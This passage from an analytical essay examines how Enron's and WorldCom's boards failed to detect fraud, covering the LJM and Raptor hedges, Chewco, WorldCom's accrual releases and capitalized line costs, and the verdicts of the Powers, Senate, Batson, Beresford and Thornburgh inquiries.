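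One of those subordinates, Jeffrey McMahon, then Enron's treasurer, met Skilling in March 2000 to complain. McMahon wrote in his notes for the meeting that he was under pressure to make deals he thought were against Enron's interests. Skilling remembered a conversation about McMahon's pay. Soon afterward McMahon accepted another job within Enron, and neither man told the board about the complaint.

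Senior officers also had to sign an approval sheet, a few pages long, for each LJM deal. The check marks for compliance with various controls were preprinted on the sheet. Some deals closed before anyone had completed the sheet, and the Powers Committee could not find the sheets for others.

The directors' reviews could have exposed some of this. In February 2000 Causey gave the audit committee one page listing eight deals, each with an approximate dollar value and a description of ten words or less. A year later he brought two pages listing twelve deals. Committee members told Senate staff that each review took 15 to 30 minutes, or about one to three minutes per deal for the second list. The Powers Committee heard that the reviews took 10 to 15 minutes. No member of the audit committee asked to see an approval sheet.

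The finance committee had decided in October 2000 to review the deals every quarter, but it did so only once, in February 2001, with the same two-page list. Winokur received no report for the May meeting and assumed there had been no deals. In August managers told him that Fastow had sold his interest in LJM, so no more reviews were necessary. Winokur did not ask who the buyer was. He testified that he would have wanted the reviews to continue had he known it was Kopper.

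Better reviews might still have missed the worst deals. The Powers Committee called the controls a genuine effort by the board, but pointed out that most were meant to ensure that Enron got a fair price. Checking the price would not have revealed that some of the deals may not have been real sales.

### Fastow's earnings

The directors could have avoided this difficulty by checking how much Fastow was making, since unusually large profits would have been suspicious whatever the details of the deals. In October 2000 the finance committee asked the compensation committee to do this check. Fastow had said earlier that year that he spent only three hours a week on LJM, and several directors took this to mean that he was not earning much from it.

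Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, asked Enron's senior compensation officer for the outside income of all top officers. He did not ask about Fastow by name because he did not want to start office gossip. She told him she did not have the information. He asked a second time, without success, and then let the matter drop.

A year later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Fastow had made more than $7 million from LJM. The board then had LeMaistre and John Duncan phone him. Enron's general counsel had drafted a script for the call, and LeMaistre moved a sentence thanking Fastow to the beginning before reading from it. Fastow told them he had earned $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin, and the board put Fastow on leave the next day, October 24, 2001.

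John Duncan denied that more questions would have helped, and the call is some of the best evidence on that point. Fastow gave the total when the directors asked for it, and it was broadly consistent with the tax documents that the Powers Committee later saw. But when LeMaistre asked whether any employees besides Fastow and Kopper had benefited from LJM, Fastow falsely said no. He might also have been less candid a year earlier, before the newspapers and the Securities and Exchange Commission began investigating. But the directors could have checked his answer by requiring him to hand over his tax return from the partnerships, which the Powers Committee did not consider improper.

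Batson quoted a January 2001 email in which Mintz reported that Fastow believed Skilling would shut down LJM if he knew how much Fastow had made on the Rhythms deal. Mintz added that Fastow was perhaps right.

### What managers hid

Chewco is the directors' strongest example of concealment. In 1997 Enron needed a new partner in an investment fund to keep the fund's debt off its balance sheet. Accounting rules required an independent owner to control the new partner and supply at least 3 percent of its capital. Fastow picked Kopper to run the new partner, Chewco, which Enron and Kopper then financed almost entirely with debt.

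The board's executive committee considered the Chewco deal by telephone on November 5, 1997, because Chewco needed loan guarantees from Enron. Fastow presented the deal and Kopper was on the call, but the Powers Committee found no sign that either man disclosed Kopper's role. According to Batson, Fastow described Chewco to the board as "unaffiliated" with Enron. Skilling knew Kopper was managing Chewco and believed he had told the board at some point, but the Powers Committee found no other evidence that he had.

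In 2001 Enron acknowledged that Chewco had never met the rules. Correcting this and a similar mistake at LJM1 removed $508 million from Enron's reported profits for 1997 to 2000. Kopper and a friend had received more than $10 million on an investment of $125,000. A director could have asked who owned Chewco, but the answer would have come from Fastow and Kopper.

When Enron ended the Rhythms deal in 2000, Fastow let a few other Enron employees invest in a partnership called Southampton that shared in LJM1's gains. Two of them each put in $5,800 and received $1 million within about two months. Some of the investors were representing Enron in its dealings with LJM at the time. The directors learned about Southampton only from the Powers investigation.

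Causey's lists of deals were also incomplete. The list for 1999 left out two of the ten deals, and the list for 2000 left out Enron's repurchases of assets it had sold to LJM. Enron had bought back five of the seven assets it sold to LJM in late 1999, some of them within months. A director who saw the sales and repurchases together might well have asked whether the sales were real. Causey said he did not know the lists were incomplete.

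Mintz knew about the repurchases, and Batson asked him why he and other officers had not told the audit committee about them in February 2001. He answered that the directors had a substantial opportunity to ask whether there was anything else they should know, and that he did not recall them asking. This is a poor excuse, and such a general question probably would not have brought the repurchases to light. The committee had reportedly asked Andersen much the same thing that month and learned nothing.

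Managers also kept quiet about the failure of the Raptors, Enron's hedging entities. By February 2001, two of them owed Enron about $175 million more than they could pay. Causey and Buy received a daily report showing this figure, but apparently neither told the directors. The shortfall reached about $500 million in March, and managers covered it through the refinancing that John Duncan later complained about. According to Batson, Enron's in-house lawyers had looked for a way to avoid asking the board to approve the extra shares the refinancing required. In October, managers told the directors about an anonymous employee's letter but apparently not about its warnings on the Raptors.

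It is less clear whether Fastow misled the directors about LJM2's profits. In May 2000 he told the finance committee that the projected return was about 18 percent a year. At an investor meeting that October, LJM claimed a return of 69 percent for its first year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The Powers Committee cited a projected return of 51 percent from the same meeting. The 18 percent figure may have been honest when Fastow gave it, because the Raptors, which were very profitable for LJM2, came later. But there is no sign that he corrected it. LJM did business almost entirely with Enron, so nearly all of its profits came at Enron's expense.

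### What one request would have revealed

Much of what the directors said they did not know was in existing documents. LJM's report to investors contained the higher return, and the offering memorandum named Kopper and Glisan. The approval sheets for the Raptors specified that LJM2 would receive the first $41 million paid out, on an investment of $30 million. With hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, asking for these documents would have been a modest precaution. Managers would also have found it much harder to falsify a document that outside investors already held than to give a misleading answer at a meeting.

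The directors said they knew of only three Raptors, but the February 2001 list they received included an entry for "Raptors I, II, III, IV", worth $127 million. The Senate subcommittee thought that asking why there were four might have led the directors to the one they had not approved. The Powers Committee was less critical of the directors, because the finance committee had reason to believe that the later Raptors were much like the first. This seems fair, since the numerals stand out mainly to someone who already knows that one of the Raptors was different.

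Enron's directors could have worked out how much the company was paying in bonuses. For 2000, executives received about $430 million under the normal bonus plan and $320 million under a special one, together equal to more than three-quarters of the company's net income of $975 million. The compensation committee had approved both plans, but apparently none of its members ever added up the payments.

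The finance committee made a similar mistake with Enron's debts. Its charter required it to monitor when they fell due, but Batson found that from 1997 until August 2001 it apparently neither requested nor received a schedule showing when everything Enron owed, on and off the balance sheet, was due. In November 2001 Enron told its banks that $11.1 billion would fall due by the end of 2002. The committee had been watching the ratios that credit agencies used, and Enron's managers had designed many of their deals to avoid affecting those ratios.

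The board's own rules made this easier. Enron raised billions of dollars through "prepays", which were in effect loans structured as advance sales of energy. The rules treated prepays as trades, and because each one included an offsetting trade, it did not count toward the limits on trading risk. Officers could therefore borrow almost unlimited amounts through prepays without a vote. By September 2001 Enron owed $4.8 billion on them. The finance committee monitored ordinary trading losses well, in Batson's view, but the system it monitored did not cover this borrowing.

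### What the directors understood

Managers often gave the directors too much information, in confusing language, so a fact could be in a briefing paper without the directors understanding it. Belfer said the level of detail in a 1998 report on Enron's financing was "numbing rather than elucidating". The papers mentioned prepays, but a director would have had to recognize that they were really debt.

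In a self-assessment from early 2001, which Batson quoted, some directors wrote that the board was too large and needed more skills in derivatives and sophisticated finance. Enron had 15 to 19 directors in these years, compared with an average of 9.4 in a survey of public companies. Ronnie Chan, who sat on both the audit and finance committees, testified that he had relied on colleagues to judge whether Andersen should do both internal and external audits. One of the colleagues he considered very qualified was Wendy Gramm, who testified that she had taken one accounting course, as an undergraduate.

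This does not make Enron a case like Theranos, because the most useful questions about LJM were simple. But on a large board, each member can assume that someone else has understood the difficult part, so Enron's directors may have had enough expertise between them and still not used it.

### The directors' pay and ties

Enron paid its directors about $350,000 a year, including stock options, and most of the outside directors had other financial ties to the company. In 2000, Enron paid John Urquhart $493,914 and John Wakeham $72,000 for consulting. Winokur was a director of a company that sold between about $370,000 and $1 million of oilfield equipment and services a year to Enron's subsidiaries. Belfer's former company had hedging arrangements with Enron worth tens of millions of dollars.

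Some of the directors' ties to Enron were charitable. Enron and Lay had given nearly $600,000 over five years to a Texas cancer center that LeMaistre and another director, John Mendelsohn, had each led. Enron and Lay's foundation had also given more than $50,000 to George Mason University and its research center where Gramm worked.

These payments fit Jeffrey Gordon's argument that companies can discourage dissent without threatening anyone, but there is little direct evidence that the payments changed a vote. Wakeham, who had a consulting contract, was the director who told Senate staff he had worried that Andersen was too close to Enron's managers. Most of the others had no such concern. The Powers Committee saw no evidence that any director had a financial interest in the partnerships. The directors may have failed to press Fastow because of financial ties, or because they trusted a colleague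 whom everyone thought brilliant and honest.

### Three verdicts

The Powers Committee worked for only about three months. It could not compel testimony, and Fastow, Kopper and Andersen gave it little or no help. Powers and one other new director, Raymond Troubh, wrote the findings about the board because Winokur had taken part in the decisions. Powers also had a tie to Enron, which had pledged $250,000 to the law school where he later became dean. He and Troubh still concluded that the board should never have approved such a serious conflict of interest. They blamed the directors for asking too little about the facts they had, though not for what managers had withheld from them, and thought that many directors had not understood the hedges they approved.

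The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations had subpoena power and looked at a wider range of matters, including executive pay and the directors' independence, but gave much less weight to what managers had hidden from the board. Its main disagreement with Powers and Troubh is over the directors' reliance on Andersen's judgment, which Powers and Troubh thought was apparently reasonable. The senators thought Andersen's approval did not excuse a board that knew the accounting was risky. They are persuasive about LJM, because a director did not need an auditor to see that Fastow had a conflict of interest, but less so about the accounting, because Andersen had told the directors both that the risk was high and that it approved.

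Batson asked whether there was enough evidence to put a claim against the directors before a jury, even if other evidence pointed the other way. On oversight of Enron's off-balance-sheet deals, he found enough evidence against only Lay and Skilling among the board's members. The outside directors deserved criticism, but he did not find enough evidence that they had abandoned their duties or consciously ignored warning signs. Enron's articles of incorporation protected them from paying damages for anything less.

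Batson reached the opposite conclusion about the outside directors' votes for the Rhythms hedge and some of the Raptors. The business judgment rule does not protect decisions that lack any rational business purpose. He thought a jury could find that some of these directors had acted in bad faith, because they had the facts they needed to see that the hedges had no such purpose. The Powers Committee's view that many directors did not understand the hedges would help them against that charge, though it also reflects poorly on their oversight.

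## Enron's hedges: could a director have seen that they did not work?

Batson thought a jury might accept the claim of bad faith, which depends on whether the outside directors could see that Enron's hedges had no rational business purpose. The hedges' main flaw was that Enron was insuring its investments with its own shares. Although the contracts were hard to follow, a director could have discovered this flaw by asking who would pay if an investment lost money.

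### The Rhythms hedge

A hedge works like insurance. A company with a risky investment finds an outside party that will cover the loss if the investment falls in value. The outside party must have enough money to pay, and it will charge for taking the risk.

Enron had good reason to hedge its shares in Rhythms NetConnections. It had bought 5.4 million of them in March 1998 at $1.85 each. Rhythms went public in April 1999 at $21 a share, and the price reached $69 on the first day. Enron had agreed not to sell before the end of the year, but it had to report every change in the stake's value as a gain or loss. The Powers Committee thought an ordinary commercial hedge would have been virtually impossible or prohibitively expensive because the stake was so large and the shares were so hard to trade.

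Yet managers told the directors in June 1999 that LJM1 would provide the hedge "at no cost to Enron" and, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, would also pay Enron $50 million in cash. LJM1 was apparently offering to insure a gain of almost $300 million in a volatile internet stock and to pay Enron for accepting the insurance. Nobody does that without getting something valuable in return, so the directors should have asked what LJM1 was getting and who would bear the loss.

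Fastow had partly answered this in his presentation. Enron held contracts to buy its own shares at a fixed price, and these contracts had become valuable as the share price rose. According to the minutes, Fastow explained that Enron would transfer this value to LJM1. Enron gave 3.4 million of its shares to LJM1. They had a market value of about $276 million, but LJM1 could not sell most of them for four years. PricewaterhouseCoopers later valued the shares at $170 million to $223 million after allowing for that restriction.

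LJM1 passed 1.6 million of the shares and $3.75 million in cash to a smaller partnership, Swap Sub, which promised to buy Enron's Rhythms shares for $56 each if Enron chose to sell. If Rhythms became worthless, keeping that promise would cost about $300 million, but LJM1's investors had put in only $16 million. Even on the first day, the promise was a liability of about $104 million, and Swap Sub had only about $84 million in assets to cover it.

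Vincent Kaminski, who ran Enron's research group, told the Powers Committee that he had strongly advised against the deal, partly because an entity funded mostly with Enron stock might be unable to pay. He said he had told Buy, the chief risk officer, but Buy did not remember the conversation. In early 2000 Kaminski's analysts estimated a 68 percent chance that Swap Sub would default.

Enron canceled the hedge that spring. Rhythms shares had fallen, and Enron calculated that its rights under the hedge were worth $207 million. But the Powers Committee estimated that, under the terms Fastow negotiated, Enron gave up over $70 million more than it received. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the board. When managers proposed the first Raptor in May 2000, the directors still believed that the Rhythms hedge had worked.

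### The Raptors

Enron used the Raptors to hedge many more of its investments in other companies. It contributed shares and rights to shares with a market value of about $537 million to Raptor I, and LJM2 put in $30 million. Raptor I then agreed to cover Enron's losses on certain investments in return for any gains on them.

Suppose an entity holds Enron shares worth 120 and has promised to cover Enron's losses on another investment. If the investment falls by 100, the entity owes Enron 100. It can pay if Enron's shares have kept their value, but if the shares have dropped 40 percent, it has only 72 and falls 28 short.

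Enron's shareholders lose in both cases. Even if the entity pays in full, it pays with shares that Enron gave it, so Enron still bears the whole loss of 100. Only the accounts differ, because Enron can report a gain on the hedge that cancels the loss on the investment. The Powers Committee concluded that Enron was in effect "hedging risk with itself".

Enron's contracts on its own shares had gained value, but accounting rules generally stopped it from reporting that gain as income. Enron used the Raptors to get around those rules. Although the gain was real, using it to cover investment losses was no more a hedge than paying for fire damage out of savings is insurance. A rising share price could also let Enron hide more losses, which helped to keep the share price up. When Enron's shares and its investments fell together, the Raptors owed more and had less to pay with.

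Raptor I owed Enron $400 million for its initial assets, so Enron calculated that Raptor I could absorb losses of only about $217 million. A 40 percent fall in the value of its Enron stock would have used up nearly all of that capacity before it had covered any of Enron's losses.

Raptor III was even more fragile. Its main asset was a stake in New Power, an energy retailer that Enron had created, and it was meant to protect Enron against a fall in New Power's shares. Whenever the share price fell, Raptor III owed Enron more and had less to pay it with. The shares closed at $27 on their first day of trading in October 2000 and were below $10 by mid-November. Almost any director could have understood this flaw, but managers never asked the board to approve Raptor III.

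LJM2 had little reason to care whether the Raptors could pay, since each one paid it about $40 million before doing any hedging. This made LJM2 unusually willing to accept Enron's terms. In September 2000, for example, Enron and Fastow arranged a hedge on Enron's shares in Avici Systems, a technology company, but dated it August 3, when Avici's shares had reached a record $162.50. The shares had since fallen to about $95, and the earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses in that quarter's accounts. A partner with its own money at stake would have refused to cover a loss that had already happened. The Powers Committee found no direct evidence of why the two sides chose August 3.

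Enron supported the Raptors as they weakened. In October 2000 it promised to compensate Raptor I if Enron's shares fell below $81, so Enron was insuring the entity that was supposed to insure it. By March 2001 the shares were trading at around $60, below the original structure's break-even price of $75.89 given in a Justice Department trial exhibit, *Raptor Credit Capacity Before & After Restructuring*. The refinancing that month let Enron record a loss of $36.6 million instead of $504 million.

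### What the hedges hid

The Powers Committee compared Enron's reported earnings with what they would have been without income from the Raptors. The figures below are in millions of dollars, before tax, and leave out the cost of closing the Raptors.

| Quarter | Reported earnings | Earnings without the Raptors |
|---|---:|---:|
| July–September 2000 | 364 | 295 |
| October–December 2000 | 286 | –176 |
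| January–March 2001 | 536 | 281 |
| April–June 2001 | 530 | 490 |
| July–September 2001 | –210 | –461 |
| Total | 1,506 | 429 |

More than two-thirds of the reported total came from the Raptors, and in late 2000 they turned a loss into a profit. The committee cautioned that Enron might have managed its investments differently without the Raptors. The gap between the two columns therefore shows what the Raptors added to the accounts, but Enron's results without them could have been better or worse than those in the last column.

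Enron closed the Raptors in September 2001, when they had assets of about $2.5 billion and debts of about $3.2 billion. It paid LJM2 another $35 million to end the arrangement. Enron took a resulting charge of $710 million before tax, or $544 million after tax, and announced it on October 16 along with the $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity.

About $1 billion of the equity cut corrected an accounting error. Enron had issued shares, and promises of shares, to the Raptors in exchange for notes, which are written promises to pay. It had then counted the notes as an increase in shareholders' equity. It should have left equity unchanged, because the Raptors had not yet paid the money they owed on the notes. The other $200 million or so came from closing the Raptors.

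At a meeting on October 8, managers had told the directors to expect a charge of about $800 million. Most of the directors interviewed by Senate staff said they left the meeting thinking the company was still on track, because this was a one-time loss. They said no one had mentioned the equity cut. Most learned of it from *The Wall Street Journal*, and several said it was what first made them realize Enron was in trouble.

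### Which flaws needed an accountant

No one could reasonably have expected a director to find the mistake over the notes, or to see that Swap Sub had broken the same rule on outside equity as Chewco. The rule also required the independent owner's 3 percent to stay at risk, and Swap Sub failed this test. Correcting the mistake removed $95 million from Enron's reported profit for 1999, and Andersen's chief executive told Congress that his firm had misjudged whether Swap Sub met the rule. The Raptors raised a similar problem because LJM2 had already recovered its investment, as Fastow told LJM2's investors in April 2001.

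Some flaws were hard for even an expert to find without all the facts. In the March 2001 refinancing, Enron sold shares to the Raptors at a 23 percent discount because the Raptors could not sell or hedge them for four years. Kaminski's group calculated the discount, but nobody told the group that Enron was also hedging the same shares for the Raptors, which undermined the reason for a discount. Kaminski saw the contradiction when he learned of the hedge months later.

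A director could have worked out who would pay for the losses without accounting knowledge or a full understanding of the contracts. Only Enron and LJM2 had put anything into the Raptors, and however many entities stood between them, the structure could not pay out more than they had put in. According to slides shown to the finance committee in May 2000, Raptor I could provide about $200 million of protection. A director who asked how much LJM2 was investing could have learned that it was $30 million, so the other $170 million could come only from Enron.

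The slides contained other clues. They disclosed that Raptor I would hold Enron stock and that its protection would grow as Enron's share price rose, so an obvious question was what would happen if the price fell. They listed a substantial fall as a risk and suggested that Enron could respond by ending the arrangement early, which would have handed the losses back to Enron. The corporate secretary apparently wrote during the meeting, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility". If her note reflects what managers told the committee, they had come close to admitting that the hedge left the economic risk with Enron.

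The directors also learned that Enron would buy the right to sell about seven million of its own shares to Raptor I at a fixed price. Enron would benefit only if its share price fell well below its level at the time. The Powers Committee could see no business purpose for the purchase other than to move $41 million to LJM2.

A director could also usefully have asked whether anyone else wanted LJM2's place in the deal. Another trial exhibit, the Justice Department's *Benefits to Enron Summary*, lists "None" for other equity investors bidding on the Raptors. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic, because managers may not have looked for other bidders.

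Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee, did ask who would pay for the Raptors' losses. She told Congress in February 2002 that the Raptors had owed Enron more than $700 million when she met Lay in August 2001 (CNN transcript, 2002). They had essentially no other business, so they must have lost that money, and she urged Lay to find out who had borne the loss. If Enron's shareholders were going to bear it through a future issue of stock, she thought the company had a very large problem. Watkins was an accountant and, unlike the outside directors, knew the size of the shortfall. But in May 2000 the directors could have asked who would pay if the Raptors lost money in the future.

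### The directors' defense

The directors could reply that Andersen had approved the structures, which it had also helped to design. One speaker at a congressional hearing, in another CNN transcript, stressed that the approval reached Andersen's technical group in Chicago and called the dispute a "game of dueling accountants". The Powers Committee accepted this defense on the accounting. However, an auditor's view that the rules allow a hedge does not establish that anyone will pay. The committee also thought the board should have sent the proposal to its audit committee after seeing "accounting scrutiny" first on the list of risks.

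Managers had presented the Raptors as an ingenious innovation, which probably discouraged questions. A director who expects something new and clever may not be surprised to find it confusing, and may be embarrassed to ask a basic question. But the finance committee included experienced investors, who would have known that a hedge is supposed to pass risk to someone else.

The directors had a better excuse for what happened later, because managers hid the shortfall and the March 2001 refinancing from them. HeraldNet's *Taking stock of Enron's board* reports that the board's lawyer, Eggleston, also said managers had not disclosed that the entities were not creditworthy. But the original slides had listed the other party's credit as a risk, so the directors knew from the start that the Raptors might not be able to pay.

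Even when a director asked a good question, the board did not always act on the answer. In April 2001, at Winokur's request, the finance committee received a chart showing how many shares Enron might have to issue if its share price fell. For three of the Raptors, the figure was about 35 million shares if the price dropped to $40 and the entities' own assets became worthless. The chart also mentioned the March refinancing, which the directors later said they had not known about. After seeing the chart, the committee let the Raptors continue. At the Senate hearing, Winokur acknowledged that Enron had kept some of the risk, but insisted that it had pledged contracts on its stock and not the stock itself. The senators thought this made no difference, since the Raptors had a claim on Enron's shares either way.

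## WorldCom: false accounts that looked normal to the board

Beresford and colleagues reviewed the papers and slides that WorldCom's board received from 1999 to 2002 and found nothing that should have made a reasonable director suspect the accounts. They called the information "both false and plausible" and saw no sign that any director except Ebbers and Sullivan knew about the fraud. Enron's finance committee, by contrast, saw slides that hinted at the Raptors' main flaw. WorldCom is therefore the best case for the claim that managers deceived the directors. But the investigators also thought the board was so detached that it would probably have missed all but the most flagrant fraud.

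### Releasing money set aside for bills

The bills for WorldCom's line costs could arrive months after the calls. Accounting rules required WorldCom to estimate these bills and count them as an expense immediately. The estimate stayed in the accounts as a debt, called an accrual, until WorldCom paid. If the bills turned out lower than expected, WorldCom had to reduce, or "release", the accrual, which lowered its reported line costs for that quarter. If it had accrued $100 million and the bills came to only $92 million, it would release $8 million, and its profit before tax would rise by the same amount.

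WorldCom's managers released accruals without checking whether the company still needed the money. When there was a surplus, they often saved it for a bad quarter, although the rules required them to release it as soon as they found it. They also used accruals meant for other expenses to reduce reported line costs.

These releases grew from $40 million in the second quarter of 1999 to $828 million in the third quarter of 2000, and totaled about $3.3 billion by the end of that year. Sullivan, Myers and the director of general accounting, Buddy Yates, ordered them in the weeks after each quarter ended. The only documentation on file for one $239 million release was a Post-it note with the amount written on it.

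In early 2000 Myers and Yates asked Timothy Schneberger, who managed some of the international line costs, to release $370 million. He refused and would not tell them the account number. One of Yates's staff got the number from a junior analyst in Schneberger's group, and headquarters made the entry itself. The manager of the international voice accounts later calculated that headquarters had left those accounts about $383 million short.

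This method could not last, because a company can release only the accruals it has set aside, and by the end of 2000 WorldCom had almost no large ones left.

### Turning costs into assets

By then the business was also getting worse. WorldCom had signed long leases for network capacity, expecting traffic that never came, and it could not end them without heavy penalties. In early 2001 Sullivan and Myers told the managers responsible for line costs to bring those costs back to about 41 percent of revenue, the level reported a year earlier. The managers considered this impossible, because the earlier figure had depended on releasing accruals. On April 17 one of them wrote that his group had "turned over all the rocks" without finding a solution, but on April 26 WorldCom announced line costs of 42 percent of revenue.

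WorldCom had inflated its profits mainly by capitalizing line costs, or recording them as assets. Line costs are the fees it paid to use other companies' networks. A company that buys a cable may treat it as an asset and spread the cost over the years it expects to use it. But a fee for using someone else's network is an operating cost, which the company must deduct from profit right away. By treating such fees as assets, WorldCom postponed the deduction. It still had to pay the bills, so the accounting change gave it no extra cash.

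Myers and Yates had rejected a similar suggestion from a manager in general accounting in July 2000 because they could find no support for it in the accounting rules, but less than a year later they helped Sullivan do it.

In the second quarter of 2001, WorldCom reported a pre-tax profit of $159 million after capitalizing $560 million of line costs. Subtracting those costs gives a loss of $401 million. The same calculation turns two later profits into losses, as shown in the table (in millions of dollars).

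| Quarter | Reported profit before tax | Line costs capitalized | Result without capitalizing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April–June 2001 | 159 | 560 | –401 |
| October–December 2001 | 401 | 841 | –440 |
| January–March 2002 | 240 | 818 | –578 |

WorldCom also capitalized $544 million in the first quarter of 2001 and $743 million in the third, but it would have made a profit in those quarters anyway. The five amounts add up to $3.5 billion. The last column corrects only for capitalized line costs, not for WorldCom's other improper entries.

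Sullivan later argued that the company should not have to count the cost of unused capacity until customers were using and paying for it. The amounts do not fit this explanation. In early 2001, managers had identified about $971 million of costs that WorldCom might defer over the whole year, but it capitalized almost $2.7 billion. It also recorded some of the costs as furniture and fixtures. Andersen (the old auditor), KPMG (the new one) and the investigators' accounting advisers all concluded that the treatment was wrong.

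Managers also inflated revenue, though by much less. Beresford and colleagues found $958 million of improper revenue in a period when WorldCom reported about $110 billion in revenue. Even small additions mattered, because Ebbers had promised investors double-digit growth. In June 2001 Sullivan warned him in a voicemail that the monthly revenue report already contained "accounting fluff". After the fraud came out, a federal court appointed Richard Breeden, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to monitor WorldCom. In *Restoring Trust*, Breeden (2003) put the overstatement of income at $11 billion or more, above the about $9 billion of improper entries that Beresford and colleagues had identified.

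### What the directors saw

The directors received a packet about a week before each regular meeting. Its financial section was 15 to 35 pages long, and line costs were one of about ten items on a single page. At the meeting, Sullivan typically spoke for half an hour. He used no notes and could answer detailed questions, and the directors considered him an outstanding finance chief.

When a company pays for network capacity it cannot fill, its line costs should take up a growing share of its revenue. A careful director would have looked for such a rise, but the false entries hid it. In the first quarter of 2001, they lowered reported line costs by $771 million, to $4.108 billion, or 42 percent of revenue rather than 50. The reported share stayed at about 42 percent throughout 2001, when the true figure was typically above 50.

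The only remaining clue was that the ratio of line costs to revenue hardly moved. Beresford and colleagues called this "a striking coincidence" in a changing business, but they did not think it would have made the directors suspicious, and even Andersen apparently found it reassuring. Total line costs also fell by about 9 percent in the second quarter of 2001. The directors knew that managers were trying to cut costs, so the fall looked like good management.

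Sullivan's slides usually compared actual results with the budget, and by mid-2001 the false entries had pushed line costs so far below budget that the gap might have raised questions. That September the budget staff, acting on instructions, retroactively lowered the 2001 line cost budget by $2.7 billion. After Enron collapsed, Sullivan assured the directors that WorldCom's accounting was conservative and that the company was not like Enron.

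One set of slides, prepared for the board in June 2001, contained a possible warning. It showed revenue growth of $48 million so far that quarter, against a projected $230 million. A director who remembered those figures might have asked how WorldCom went on to meet its target. But the investigators could not confirm that anyone showed the slides at the meeting, and a shortfall partway through a quarter is not evidence of fraud.

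### Keeping information in a small circle

Few people at WorldCom could see the whole company's accounts. Headquarters was in Mississippi, the staff who tracked physical assets were in Texas, and the main legal department was in Washington. Employees described the departments as "silos" whose staff knew their own department's costs and revenues but not those of others. If an accountant objected that headquarters had taken too much from his accruals, senior managers could reply that the company as a whole had enough, and he had no way to check.

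The accounting system had the same weakness. According to Breeden, accountants at headquarters could create or erase figures simply by saying that Sullivan or Ebbers wanted it, and accountants elsewhere generally could not see the changes.

Myers and Yates helped hide headquarters' adjustments to line costs. In September 2000 Myers told Sullivan that they had stopped producing a line cost report that showed the adjustments. The next year he had the person in charge of the system's security keep internal auditors out of the part that contained the adjustments. When an employee asked about a $150 million reduction in line costs to find out whether it affected a state tax return, Yates asked the company's tax lawyer to stop the inquiry. Managers also altered some of the documents they gave to Andersen.

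Restricting access mattered because the entries were easy to recognize. In the spring of 2002 Robert Pierson, who worked in operations, received full access to the system for another project. He found the entries within minutes and said they "jumped off the page", because they were large and were round numbers.

But more employees learned of the fraud as it continued. The staff who kept the list of WorldCom's assets had to add assets that did not exist, and those who reported capital spending had to include spending that nobody had approved. By early 2002, people in both groups were refusing to handle the entries. Brian Higgins, a manager in capital reporting, told his boss, Sanjeev Sethi, that he would not take part. Sethi did the work himself and later said he had feared losing his job because his immigration status depended on it.

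Breeden estimated that fewer than 100 of the company's more than 55,000 employees took part in the fraud. The investigators found no evidence that any employee told the board about it before the internal auditors did in June 2002. WorldCom had several honest insiders of the kind John Duncan wished for at Enron, and some employees had complained to their supervisors. But the outside directors had almost no contact with employees and had set up no way for them to report concerns.

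### The check that might have worked

The capitalized line costs appeared in the accounts as capital spending, the money a company invests in equipment and other lasting assets. Beresford and colleagues thought this gave a more attentive board its best chance of noticing the fraud. The directors had wanted capital spending cut, especially after WorldCom lowered its earnings forecast in November 2000. The table compares the capital spending figures the directors saw with actual spending, in millions of dollars.

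| Quarter | Shown to the board | Really spent |
|---|---:|---:|
| January–March 2001 | 2,235 | 1,691 |
| April–June 2001 | 2,033 | 1,473 |
| July–September 2001 | 1,786 | 1,044 |
| October–December 2001 | 1,785 | 944 |
| January–March 2002 | about 1,250 | 462 |

In the last quarter of 2000, before the capitalizing began, spending was $2,418 million. A year later, reported spending had fallen by 26 percent and real spending by 61 percent. The directors saw the steady decline they had asked for. To notice a problem, they would have had to know that the people running the network were making much deeper cuts.

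The directors could have found this out without much difficulty. The capital reporting group produced two versions of its monthly spending report, one with the false entries and one without, and widely circulated only the accurate version. Ron Beaumont, the chief operating officer, ran most of the departments that spent the money and sometimes spoke to the board about capital spending. A director could have asked him how much those departments had spent and compared his answer with Sullivan's slide. In the last quarter of 2001, the two figures would have differed by $841 million, which a director could have seen without accounting training.

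For the board meeting in May 2002, Pierson prepared a slide that split the $4.9 billion capital budget into $2.4 billion for operations and $2.5 billion labeled "Corporate". Sullivan persuaded Beaumont to remove the split, apparently because he feared the directors would ask what the corporate spending was, although their record suggested they were unlikely to ask.

Other evidence suggests that the check might have failed. In 2001 Beaumont noticed that his own figures did not match the published ones. He asked Sullivan why, never got an answer he understood, and dropped the matter because he trusted Sullivan. Sales representatives from Nortel, a supplier, complained that they were not getting a fair share of WorldCom's spending, apparently without suspecting that much of it was fictitious. Beresford and colleagues themselves called the idea that the board might have noticed "quite speculative".

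A director who asked Sullivan might also have believed his answer. When Sullivan defended the entries to the directors in June 2002, some of those who were not accountants found his argument reasonable, and some thought KPMG did not understand the industry well enough. KPMG rejected the argument, and so did Andersen once it knew about the entries. A director would therefore have needed to find the discrepancy and then check Sullivan's explanation with an outside accountant.

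Comparing WorldCom with its competitors was a less promising way to detect the fraud. WorldCom was reporting strong growth and steady costs while the rest of the industry struggled, and the investigators thought this deserved questions. But Wall Street made the comparison constantly and drew the wrong conclusion. In Next TV's *Armstrong vindicated*, Michael Armstrong, who had run AT&T, complained that critics had judged his company against WorldCom's false revenues, margins and costs. They had taken the gap as a sign that AT&T was doing badly. WorldCom's directors had even more reason to believe that their company was better run.

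### A board that did not ask

The bankruptcy court appointed Dick Thornburgh to examine WorldCom's management. He left most of the accounting fraud to prosecutors and looked at decisions the directors had taken part in. According to the *Second Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner* (2003), the board agreed in September 2000 to buy Intermedia, a communications company, for $6 billion after a 35-minute telephone meeting. Some directors had no more than two hours' notice, and none received any papers. The board had approved the $2 billion purchase of another company, SkyTel, after a presentation of about 15 minutes. The directors cannot blame deception for these votes, because they knew how little they had been told.

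Many directors and officers told Thornburgh that they had privately doubted Ebbers's or Sullivan's decisions. He told senators that he had found no evidence that any of them had tried to stop the conduct they doubted (Thornburgh, 2003, *Statement of Dick Thornburgh, WorldCom Bankruptcy Examiner*).

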